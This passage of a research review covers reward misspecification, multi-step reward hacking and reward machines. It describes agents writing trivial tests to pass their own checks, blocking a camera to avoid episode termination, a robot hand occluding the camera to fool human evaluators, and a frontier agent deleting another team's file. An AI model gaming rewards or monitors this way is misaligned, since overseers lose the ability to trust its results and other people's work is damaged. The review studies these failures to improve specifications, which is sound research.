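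Pan and colleagues looked for such reversals in 2022. They trained agents on nine deliberately misspecified rewards in four simulated settings (road traffic, COVID policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid), and also measured the true reward, the one they actually cared about. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, and in some settings also the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions or the quality of their observations. The more capable agents often earned more of the misspecified reward and less of the true reward. Five of the nine misspecified rewards led to a drop in true reward, and in four of those cases the agents' behaviour also changed suddenly.

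In one traffic task, the true aim was to keep commuting times and accelerations low, but the designers rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes. Agents with small networks let a car merge from a slip road onto the main road, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. The main road had far more cars, so the average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because the stopped car never arrived.

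The other four misspecified rewards did not cause this kind of damage. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks steered better, survived longer and also scored more points. Greater skill is therefore dangerous only when the specified reward has an exploitable flaw that a weaker agent would miss. Repeated reward is only one such flaw, as the traffic example shows.

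### Gaming spread over several steps

Language-model agents act by writing text, such as commands or code. Developers often score a whole episode, for instance by running tests on the finished program. An agent scored this way may be unable to collect a small reward repeatedly, but it can use early steps to make a high score easier to get later.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking. They define it as an undesired strategy that earns a high return and includes at least two steps that are necessary together but insufficient separately. In one two-step experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem, and another language model rewarded it for tests that were valid and correct. Gemini then wrote a program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed.

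With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. For example, all the tests might have the same right answer, so a trivial program could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests it had not written. The reward for the program did depend on history, through the tests from the first step, but the agent had written those tests itself.

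Farquhar and colleagues propose training each step only on its own reward, as if γ were 0. To keep the agent from becoming short-sighted, an overseer adds a reward for steps that look useful for the future. The test-writing step then earns no extra reward for making the programming step easier. In ten training runs of each method, the agents trained this way earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. Potential-based shaping also rewards promising steps, but it is designed to leave the best policy unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues' method changes what the agent maximises, so that later rewards no longer count in favour of an earlier trick.

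With this method, the agent can't learn a good long-term plan unless the overseer understands why each step is useful. The method also doesn't prevent cheating within one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers. The overseer has to judge each step without seeing its results. In a task about loan applications, multi-step hacking came back when approval was based on how a fixed copy of the model performed after the step.

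Another of their experiments is similar to the coffee task. An agent on a grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 to the reward, and every step subtracts 0.01. Ending the episode limits the agent to the reward for one box, as in one version of the coffee machine. An agent that planned far enough ahead used a box to block the camera's view, then pushed both boxes into the hole and collected the reward for both. This agent was a simple table of values rather than a language model, so the trick requires only a long enough planning horizon. When the researchers trained it on immediate rewards and an overseer's approval, it did not learn to block the camera.

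### Language models in a boat race

Language models can also fall into a loop that earns reward without progress. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of small grid worlds from 2017 into text. In one of them, Boat Race, an agent earns a visible reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden score measures real progress around the track. GPT-5-mini, which had no training on the task, ended up stepping onto an arrow tile and back off. It wrote in its reasoning that it was going back and forth, but continued.

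Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the visible reward. Models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters reached a visible reward of about 22 with a hidden score near 0. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without this training and had a hidden score of about 48, but its visible reward was only about 24. The paper attributes the failure to poor exploration, since the trained models found the loop at once and never tried a full lap. But completing laps earned only about two points more than looping, so the reward also gave them little incentive to switch. A reward machine that rewarded each arrow only after the boat had crossed the previous one would have made the difference much larger.

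Some of the untrained models' failures happened simply because the prompts did not tell them the goal. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22. That was still less than half of what the lap-completing model scored without instructions.

More recent models vary widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Pan and colleagues had expected gaming to become more pronounced as agents improved, unless developers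 took countermeasures. The low rates for some of the strongest models show that more capable models do not necessarily cheat more.

These rates include cheating from all causes, so they don't measure how much comes from rewards that ignore history. Faisal lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The agent did not collect the same reward repeatedly, and a memory bit would not have prevented the deletion.

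## Mistakes people make when they write sequential specifications

Researchers usually find a fault in a reward after an agent has exploited it. A few groups have instead watched people write rewards and formulas, or asked them to judge other people's specifications. Experts in these studies made many mistakes, even on very small problems.

### Rating single moments

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, an hour to design a reward for a simple game. The game takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. It is not hungry for one step after eating. The goal is for the agent to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible.

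Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct reward, which follows directly from the goal, is 1 for any step without hunger and 0 for any other step. All the available algorithms could learn from that reward, yet 97% of participants added some reward or penalty to guide the agent. 83% submitted a reward that worked when food and water were close together, but only 47% submitted one that worked for every layout.

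The participants thought aloud, so the researchers could see how they chose their numbers. Most of them (83%) rated how good each combination was in itself. Only 30% mentioned that the agent would add up its rewards over time. One participant reasoned that having neither need is best, having both is worst, and being free of thirst is better than being free of hunger. That gave these rewards:

| Agent's condition | Reward |
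|---|---|
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |

This is a sensible ranking of single moments, but the agent that maximises the sum stays at the water and drinks forever. To see why, suppose the food is nine steps from the water, as in the hardest layout of the smaller grid, and thirst returns ten steps after each drink, which is the average. The agent walks nine steps to the food, eats once, walks nine steps back hungry and thirsty, and drinks. The round trip earns

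9 × 0.3 + 1 + 9 × (−1) + 0.3 = −5.

In the same 20 steps, an agent that keeps drinking earns 20 × 0.3 = 6. The meal gives the highest reward of any single step, but to get it the agent has to take nine steps with the lowest reward. Under the correct reward, the round trip would earn 1 and drinking the whole time would earn 0.

Another participant chose 1, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.05 for the same four conditions. With the food nine steps away, a round trip earns 5.55 and drinking earns 10, so the agent still never eats. With the food three steps away, the agent has time for seven meals before thirst returns. The trip then takes 14 steps and earns 8.85, while drinking earns 7. A designer who tested the reward on the second layout would see the agent behave perfectly.

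### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

Designers mostly refine rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, look at the result, change the reward and try again. Of 24 practitioners whom Booth and colleagues surveyed, 22 had refined their latest reward this way. The reward can then become overfitted, meaning that it works well with the algorithm and settings used during the design but worse than some alternative across others.

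To measure how much the choice of algorithm matters, Booth and colleagues used Q-learning, a standard algorithm, to train agents on 5,196 rewards for the hunger game. They ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward produced about 94,000 steps without hunger at 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99.

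The discount factor can change which policy is best, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning. The learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates, doesn't affect which policy is best, but changing it still gave a correlation of only 0.11. Comparisons between four algorithms, on 107 rewards the participants had written, gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

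Participants often discarded a better reward than the one they submitted. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had tried another that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them discarded a reward that produced about 138,000 steps without hunger under one of these algorithms and submitted one that produced about 1,000.

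### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Published rewards contain the same kind of error. Knox's lecture in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives a minimal case. A car receives 1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. If it drives for four steps and then crashes, its return is 3, while a car that stays parked gets 0. Each reward has the right sign, but together they rank a drive that ends in a crash above staying parked.

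Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. For nine of the papers, they could calculate the undiscounted return of a car that crashes halfway to its destination and of a car that never leaves its parking spot. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return.

The other two rewards passed this test but tolerated very frequent crashes. One, which Isele and colleagues used in 2018 for crossing intersections, gave 1 for a successful crossing, −10 for a collision and a penalty of 0.01 per step. Ignoring the small time penalty, a car that crashes on one crossing in 11 has an expected return of

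(10/11) × 1 − (1/11) × 10 = 0,

the same as a parked car. Any car that crashes less often than that does better by driving. Knox and colleagues converted such thresholds into kilometres per collision and compared them with American accident statistics. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than their estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest would approve a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

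A designer may want to keep the crash penalty low because a clumsy agent that faces a high penalty from the start may learn that it is safest never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can begin with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. Either way, the final reward ranks whole trips correctly.

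### How people misread temporal logic

An LTL formula describes a whole sequence, so its writer doesn't have to balance rewards for separate moments but does have to know what the operators mean. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began studying how people understand LTL (*Little Tricky Logic*) after a speaker made a mistake while introducing it at a research talk and the audience did not notice.

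The study had four rounds of tests. In the first, 90 students in a logic course wrote questions for one another, which revealed likely misunderstandings. The later rounds tested 57 more students, 29 researchers who had met LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Participants translated between English and formulas in both directions, and judged whether sequences satisfied a formula.

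| Group | Wrong when writing a formula | Wrong when explaining a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

Reward designers have to write formulas, and writing them caused about twice as many errors as reading them. The most common writing error was leaving out an "always". Without it, the rule "if red is on, it is off at the next step" applies only to the first step of the sequence and doesn't constrain the light afterwards.

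People also made mistakes with "until". In LTL, "red until blue" is false if the blue light never comes on, but half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 missed this requirement. Someone who writes a safety rule such as "not office until coffee" may only want to keep the agent out of the office, but the formula also requires the agent to fetch coffee at some point.

A third error is to specify that an event has a last occurrence when the intent is that it occurs exactly once. Asked to write that the red light is on in exactly one state, some participants wrote "eventually (red and, from the next state on, always not red)". This formula requires only that there be a last time when the light is on, so the light may have gone on and off ten times before that. Two researchers in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems, made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues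 found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. A designer who specified "exactly one delivery" in this way would permit any number of deliveries above zero. To rule out earlier ones, the formula has to begin "not delivery until".

In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), Greenman, Prasad and colleagues studied formulas about finite sequences, the kind that designers compile into reward machines. They collected more than 3,000 answers in five surveys. Two classes at a British university got 21% and 25% of their written formulas wrong. An American class that was new to LTL got 66% wrong in one survey and 63% in another.

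The remaining survey went to people at a research symposium on this logic, and they got 34% of their formulas wrong. They had been asked to finish in 15 minutes, and each answered a random selection of the questions, so the figures don't show that experts are worse than students. Only 11 of the 24 said they knew the finite version well. Even so, people familiar with temporal logic made errors in formulas about just one or two coloured lights.

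People can also misread a specification by overlooking that the sequence is finite. On an infinite sequence, a blinking light satisfies the rule "always, if red is on, then it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that". On a finite sequence, the rule fails if the red light ever comes on, because each red step requires another red step two steps later, and the last red step has none. Seven respondents explained the rule without noticing this. An agent rewarded for satisfying it would have to keep the light off for the whole episode.

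### Three faulty formulas

An agent that optimises a faulty formula may behave correctly in one situation and absurdly in another. For example, someone who wants coffee delivered might write "eventually coffee and eventually office", which requires both events but sets no order. Suppose the agent is on the office grid from the first section, with the coffee machine at (3,6) and the office at (4,4). It receives a reward of 1 when the formula first becomes true, and the discount factor is 0.9.

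From the usual starting square, (4,6), the agent needs four moves if it fetches the coffee first and five if it visits the office first, so it delivers the coffee and the error has no visible effect. From (4,5), one square nearer the office, visiting the office first takes four moves and fetching the coffee first takes five. The agent enters the office without coffee, walks to the coffee machine and stops there, because this earns 0.9³, or about 0.73, while a proper delivery earns 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The correct formula puts one event inside the other: "eventually (coffee and, from then on, eventually office)".

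The second faulty formula is "always, if there is a request, then eventually an answer". Suppose office workers press a button to ask for coffee, and the robot gets a reward of 1 at the end of the day if the formula has held. There are ten requests, and the robot has a 95% chance of answering each in time. Its chance of answering all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If it unplugs the button in the morning, nobody can make a request, so the formula holds and the robot is certain to get its reward. An "if … then" rule is true whenever the "if" part never happens, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction.

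Obvious repairs still leave loopholes. If the formula also requires at least one request, the best plan is to answer one and then unplug the button, which succeeds 95% of the time. If the designer instead rewards each answered request, the robot has a reason to provoke unnecessary requests. A rule that the button must stay connected prevents unplugging, but the designer has to think of it, and the robot may still be able to lock the door to the room where the button is.

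Engineers who verify hardware and software have automatic checks for vacuity, which occurs when a formula is true only because the situation it covers never arises. To check the formula "every request is eventually answered", a program replaces "eventually answered" with something impossible, which turns the formula into "there is never a request". If the system satisfies even this version, the program warns that the original formula may be true for the wrong reason. The check would catch a robot that unplugs the request button in the morning so that no requests arrive, but not one that answers a single request first. *Little Tricky Logic* adds that a formula can pass such checks and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic.

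The third error is omission. The corrected coffee formula gets the order right but leaves out the decorations, so the optimal agent walks over a vase whenever that shortens the trip. Knox and colleagues quote an earlier paper's observation that leaving something out "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. Their example is a car that may learn to accelerate and brake sharply because it is rewarded for progress but not for its passengers' comfort.

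A careful reader can find the first error in the formula itself, and the second by asking how the "if" part might fail to happen. To find the third, the reader has to know there are vases in the office. A checklist from outside the formula can help here. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car.

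### Whether people can spot a faulty specification

Advocates of formal languages often say that people can read and check the specifications. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, none of which had been tested on anyone but the papers' own authors.

Siu and colleagues tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw maps for a game of capture the flag and rules in signal temporal logic for the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win (making the specification "valid"), some such plan could lose, or no plan could obey the rules. On average they were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

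The participants tended to judge specifications valid, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although a single losing plan is enough to make a specification invalid. For a reward designer, accepting an invalid specification is a worse mistake than rejecting a valid one, because an optimising agent may find the losing plan that the designer overlooked.

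Translating the formulas into indented English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher. They were also very confident, and just as confident when wrong as when right.

These participants were judging other people's rules in an unfamiliar game, without software to help them. People who write a specification know what it is for, which may help them see errors or may lead them to read the intended meaning into the formula. Booth and colleagues suggest that reward machines could help designers by making the task's structure explicit, but they did not test this, and none of the other experiments here used reward machines. A formal language gives the specification an exact meaning that a person or a program can examine, but someone still has to decide what to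 check. The evidence does not support the claim that a formal language by itself makes a reward safer.

### Checking a specification against examples

One way to prompt the right question is to show the author a sequence of events and ask whether it should earn the reward. For the first faulty formula, which doesn't specify an order, "office, then coffee" would be enough. If the author rejects that sequence, the formula must be wrong. A program can find such a sequence if it has both the formula as written and a plausible alternative. It compiles each into a finite automaton and searches for the shortest sequence of labels that one accepts and the other rejects.

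The catalogue of common errors could supply the alternatives. Greenman and colleagues recommend that tools look for these errors and check that users meant what they wrote. For the "exactly once" mistake, a tool could show a sequence in which the light comes on early, goes off and comes on again. For finite sequences, it could report how many steps a sequence must have to satisfy the formula. Greenman's group has built an online LTL tutor based on these findings, but has not reported how much it reduces errors. Siu and colleagues propose having people choose the valid specification from several, instead of judging whether a single one is valid, so that they can't simply approve what they see.

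Working with examples did not clearly help people when it was tested directly. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked 55 people to judge ten specifications each in a similar game. One group just answered. The other two groups first had to build example paths, either three winning paths to call a specification valid or one losing path to call it invalid. The software also showed one of these two groups whether each path obeyed the rules. Overall accuracy was 65%, and the three groups did not differ significantly. The 65% isn't comparable with the earlier 45%, because this study allowed only two answers.

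The result is evidence against asking people to invent their own examples. Someone who hasn't noticed a loophole is unlikely to draw the path that uses it, and drawing three winning paths doesn't show that no losing path exists. The scoring may have hidden some benefit, though, because participants who received feedback could give up after three failed attempts and guess, and Hurley and colleagues counted every such guess as wrong. The experiment did not test software that searches for a losing path and shows it to the author.

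Indirect evidence suggests that judging example sequences could work better than writing formulas. In the 2024 study of finite and infinite sequences, the symposium group made errors on 8% of the sequences they matched to a formula and 34% of the formulas they wrote. Beginners made errors on 20–27% and 63–66%. Accepting or rejecting examples may be easier still, because the author compares each sequence with what they want instead of with a formula. Knox and colleagues used the same kind of comparison in their review of driving rewards, where comparing a crash with staying parked revealed the fault in seven published rewards.

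A program that generates example trips from a formula can vary only the events that have labels. If nobody has defined a label for "decoration", none of its examples will show the author a broken vase, so a person has to choose trips that do.

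## Letting language models write the reward machine

People make errors in even the smallest formulas, so several research groups have used a language model to write the reward machine. The designer describes the task in English, and the language model proposes the labels the task needs and writes a reward machine that takes them as input. Program code or a vision model detects the labels while the agent acts, and the agent trains on the rewards the machine outputs.

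### From an English sentence to a machine

In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write reward machines for grid worlds, a Minecraft-like game and simulated robot arms. In one grid task, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and get to a green square. GPT-4o proposed labels for having the key, not having it, the door being open and the agent being at the goal. Its machine gives a reward of 0.2 for taking the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal. Losing the key gives a reward of −0.2 and returns the machine to its first node, so picking up the key and dropping it yields no net reward.

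A second model, the critic, reviewed each draft against a checklist that included reward hacking, and the first model revised it. The same process produced the detectors, which are short Python functions that read the simulator's variables. The function for "has the key", for example, checks whether the object the agent is carrying is a key.

Such a detector doesn't make image-recognition errors, but it can rely on a guess about the environment. In a task with two doors, the detector for entering the goal room checks only whether the agent is in the five leftmost columns of the grid, which is correct only if the room is there. The method also needs a simulator that exposes variables such as what the robot is carrying, which a real kitchen doesn't provide.

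Agents trained with these machines solved three long grid tasks on which every baseline failed, and learned to mine a diamond in the Minecraft-like game. The researchers added the machine's reward to the environment's own reward for finishing, so the machine had to guide the agent to the goal but was not alone in defining it.

People still had to correct some of the machines. One draft had no transition for dropping the key, so the machine would have stayed in its "has key" node while the key lay on the floor. The robot-arm machine led agents to grasp an object without moving it, so a person rescaled some of the rewards to get the agents to move it.

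The published robot-arm machine still contains a loop that pays. It gives 0.2 when the gripper comes near the object and 0.4 for a grasp. Letting go costs 0.4 and returns the machine to its first node, where being near the object pays 0.2 again. Each lap therefore earns

0.2 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2.

Without discounting, fifteen laps of gripping and letting go earn more from the machine than a complete run, which earns 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.9. *ARM-FM* includes a theorem that the machine's rewards preserve the best policy, provided that no loop has a positive total. *ARM-FM* states that all its machines satisfy this condition, but this one does not. A penalty of 0.6 for letting go would fix this.

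Creus Castanyer and colleagues do not report any agent exploiting the loop, and the person who rescaled the rewards may have introduced it. Whoever introduced it, a program could have found it before training by adding up the rewards around every cycle in the reward machine.

For another 1,000 grid tasks, a different language model graded the machines and their detectors, and nobody checked the machines by hand. The grader generally marked more of them correct when a larger model had written them. These grades are weak evidence of correctness, because a grader that reads the same description as the model that wrote the machine can misunderstand it in the same way.

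### Comparison with an expert's machines

In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) compared generated reward machines with ones written by an expert, on twelve tasks in three settings: a grid with coloured shapes, a robot arm with a drawer and a window, and a 3D room where the agent picks up boxes and balls. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, wrote ten machines for each task. They counted two machines as equivalent if both had the same minimal label sequences that complete the task, up to 15 steps long.

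When Parac, Ardon and colleagues supplied the expert's labels, all 120 machines Gemma wrote were equivalent to the expert's. When Gemma also had to propose the labels, 114 were equivalent. The other six were malformed, for instance because two transitions out of the same node could apply at once. Software can catch that kind of error before any agent trains on the machine.

The instructions made a large difference. Gemma normally wrote a small machine for each independent part of a task, and software combined them. When it had to write a single machine for the whole task, only 87 of 120 machines were correct, even with the expert's labels. It failed every time on three robot tasks whose parts the robot can complete in more than one order.

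These results show that a language model can faithfully translate short, clear commands, such as putting a cube into a drawer. The researchers had also resolved some ambiguities in the prompt. For example, one command is to pick up a red box, then a green box, then a blue box, which leaves unclear whether picking up a ball on the way counts as failure. The prompt specifies that when a task has a strict order, any pickup other than the next expected one should count as failure.

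A person who asks a robot to "tidy the kitchen" has not settled whether it may throw away a half-eaten sandwich or move a letter that somebody left on the table as a reminder. Until somebody decides, there is no expert reward machine to compare with the language model's. Neither *ARM-FM* nor *RM-VLM* tests whether a language model can capture such a vague intention.

### Detecting labels in images

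*RM-VLM* uses Gemma to label recorded images, so it doesn't need access to the simulator's variables. Gemma answers one question per label, such as "Is the drawer open?". For the grid and the robot arm, it also receives one example image where the label holds and one where it doesn't. Running Gemma at every step would be slow, so a small neural network learns to predict its answers.

The agents in these experiments trained on the expert's machines, not the generated ones, so the results measure the detectors and the training method rather than the whole pipeline. In the main experiments, the agents learned from a fixed set of recordings. The baselines either imitated the recorded behaviour or used Gemma to judge progress or success on the whole task.

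| Task | Best baseline | Machine with Gemma's labels | Machine with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit three triangles in order | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Open the drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Close the drawer and window, then lock both ("Close+Lock") | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Pick up a ball, a box, then another ball | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

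The figures are success rates. The reward machine did better than the baselines on all twelve tasks, partly because it tracks which steps the agent has completed. In a separate test, Gemma estimated progress on "reach a triangle, then a circle" from images in shuffled order. Its estimates correlated with the true order at 0.54. When the researchers coloured visited objects yellow, so that each image showed what the agent had already done, the correlation rose to 0.88. When they used the labels to split the task into its two parts, the correlation reached 0.99.

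On Close+Lock, the success rate fell from 0.97 with true labels to 0.53 with Gemma's. Gemma's labels for whether the window was fully open were correct in only 59% of images. The window was open in 36% of them, so always answering "no" would have been correct in 64%. A different learning algorithm reached 0.92 on Close+Lock with the same faulty labels but did worse on the two tasks with the cube.

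### How one false label spreads

As with the faulty coffee sensor, one false label puts the machine in the wrong node and corrupts the rewards that follow. If an agent must visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order, and the detector reports a red triangle on an empty square, the agent can earn the full reward without visiting the red triangle.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues reduce this damage by keeping a probability for every node, called a belief, instead of committing to one. Let b(u) be the current probability of node u, σ a possible set of true labels and σ̂ the set that the detector reports. The new probability of node u′ is proportional to

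the sum, over all u and σ with δ(u, σ) = u′, of b(u)·P(σ | u)·P(σ̂ | σ).

Here P(σ | u) is the probability of the true labels σ when the machine is in node u, and P(σ̂ | σ) comes from the detector's error rates. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In their worked example, the agent earns 1 for reaching a red object on a grid of 64 squares. Six squares hold objects, two of them red, and every object has both a colour and a shape. The detector reports 90% of the labels that hold, and 5% of those that don't. It now reports "red" but no shape. There are two main explanations:

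- The square is empty and "red" is a false alarm: 58/64 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.037.
- The object is red and the detector missed its shape: 2/64 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.0024.

The probability that the agent has reached a red object is therefore only about 6%. The reward is the increase in the expected total, so the agent receives about 0.06 instead of 1. If the detector had reported both "red" and "circle", the probability would have been 84%.

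To test the belief, the researchers flipped each label with a probability of 2% in two grid tasks. Logic required the agent to visit all six objects in a certain order of colours, and Safety required it to reach three colours in order without touching a triangle. A machine that treated every label as correct ended up in a wrong node in 46% of the Logic episodes and 37% of the Safety episodes. Agents with this machine had success rates of 0.55 on Logic and 0.70 on Safety, compared with 0.79 and 0.85 for agents with the belief. At a flip probability of 5%, the belief raised the success rate from 0.16 to 0.52 on Logic and from 0.42 to 0.79 on Safety.

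The belief works only if its assumptions are reasonably accurate. A simpler version that didn't use the fact that colours and shapes occur together never succeeded on Logic at the 2% rate. The full version also needs the detector's error rates, which somebody has to measure against true labels. When the researchers set the assumed error rate to twice the actual 5%, success on Logic fell to zero.

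### Errors that the agent seeks out

The update assumes that the detector's errors are independent, but a detector often makes the same mistake whenever it sees the same image. Suppose it always mistakes one empty square in the example for red. If an agent stays there, the update treats every reading as new evidence that the agent has reached red. Assuming that the same labels are equally likely before and after the agent reaches red, the estimated probability that it has not reached red is multiplied by about 0.94 at each step. After 20 steps, that probability is 28%, and the agent has earned a reward of about 0.72 for standing still.

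A low average error rate gives little protection against this, because a trained agent returns to squares where it has earned reward, including those where the detector is wrong.

Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which people were the detector. Researchers were training a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, and evaluators compared short video clips of its attempts, all shown from one angle. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object without touching it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Evaluators might never have seen this misleading view if the robot had only moved randomly, but training led the robot to it.

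Vision models can fail in a similar way. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on a nut-assembly task with a vision-language model's judgement of success as its only reward. The reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. In *RoboReward* (2026), Google's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged, and only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

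The agents in *RM-VLM* had little chance to look for such weaknesses, because most of them learned from fixed recordings. Parac, Ardon and colleagues let agents explore only in the grid, where the detector was almost perfect. Their results are therefore better evidence about random errors than about errors an agent can learn to produce.

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) let agents explore a robot simulation using learned detectors. They trained the detectors on recordings with correct labels, then treated the detectors' output as true. For comparison, they trained a neural network to predict the reward for each whole task directly. Agents that used this network earned high predicted rewards but almost no true reward. With separate detectors and a reward machine, agents learned tasks such as finding a green box in a closed drawer and lifting it, which they did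 61% of the time.

Learning a few simple labels may leave an agent fewer errors to exploit than learning a whole reward. But the network also had few successful examples to learn from, so the experiment doesn't isolate this advantage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the labels can be ambiguous. A designer has to decide, for instance, whether a box counts as "lifted" when one edge rests on the table.

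### When the writer is also trained

Developers can also train a language model to write specifications, but the model may then game its own reward. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *SpecRL*, where they trained a model to write the missing specifications for finished programs. The programs were in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks proofs that a program meets its specification. Training a model to write reward machines would pose a similar difficulty.

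A specification that requires nothing can pass the verifier. The Dafny clause "ensures true" is correct for every program, much as the formula about coffee requests holds when nobody can request coffee. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested whether a specification rejects results that the program can't produce. For example, a program that finds the largest number in the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 returns 5. A specification that only requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list would also accept 100.

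The model earned up to 0.20 for code that compiled, another 0.30 if it passed the verifier, and up to 0.50 for rejecting impossible results. Under this scheme alone, an empty specification would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed the verifier would earn 0.20. The model could therefore learn to write empty specifications, so Huang and colleagues gave zero reward to these and to answers that changed the program or told the verifier to assume something without proof.

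The reward needed both of its main parts. When the researchers removed the verifier's part, a small model rejected more of the impossible results (29% instead of 22%), but fewer than 2% of its specifications passed the verifier. With the full reward, the largest model they trained passed 10% of the time on the main benchmark, up from about 5% before this training, and rejected 24% of the impossible results, up from 18%.

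This method measures how well a specification fits the program, not how well it fits what the programmer wanted. If a bug makes the program return the smallest number instead of the largest, the specification that scores highest will describe the bug. A model that writes reward machines has no finished program to imitate, so somebody would have to supply examples of behaviour that should not earn the reward.

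## Learning the automaton from rewards, questions and preferences

Some programs build a reward machine from data instead of from a description of the task. They record the rewards an agent already receives, ask a teacher questions, or collect people's judgements of episodes. Only some of these data contain information about what the designer intended.

### From observed rewards

Suppose an office robot receives rewards from a program whose rule it doesn't know. It records the labels it encounters and the rewards it gets, and looks for a machine that would have given the same rewards. Many machines fit any record. One gives every recorded history its own chain of nodes, which reproduces the record but predicts nothing about new episodes. Learning algorithms therefore search for the machine with the fewest nodes.

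The first record might be a single delivery, with the labels coffee and office and the rewards 0 and 1. The smallest machine that fits this record has one node and gives a reward of 1 for every visit to the office. The robot may then go straight to the office and get no reward, which produces a second record. The smallest machine that fits both records has two nodes.

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) automates this process. The agent trains with its current machine, stores every episode whose rewards contradict it, and computes a new machine, the smallest that fits the stored episodes. Deciding whether any machine with at most k nodes fits them is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Xu and colleagues translate the question into a logical formula for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and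 pass each formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make it true. Toro Icarte and colleagues had used a different search, which sets a maximum number of nodes and improves a candidate machine step by step, according to the summary in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020).

The agent of Xu and colleagues converges to the best policy with probability 1 if its episodes last at least

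2^(|S| + 1) · (|U| + 1) − 1

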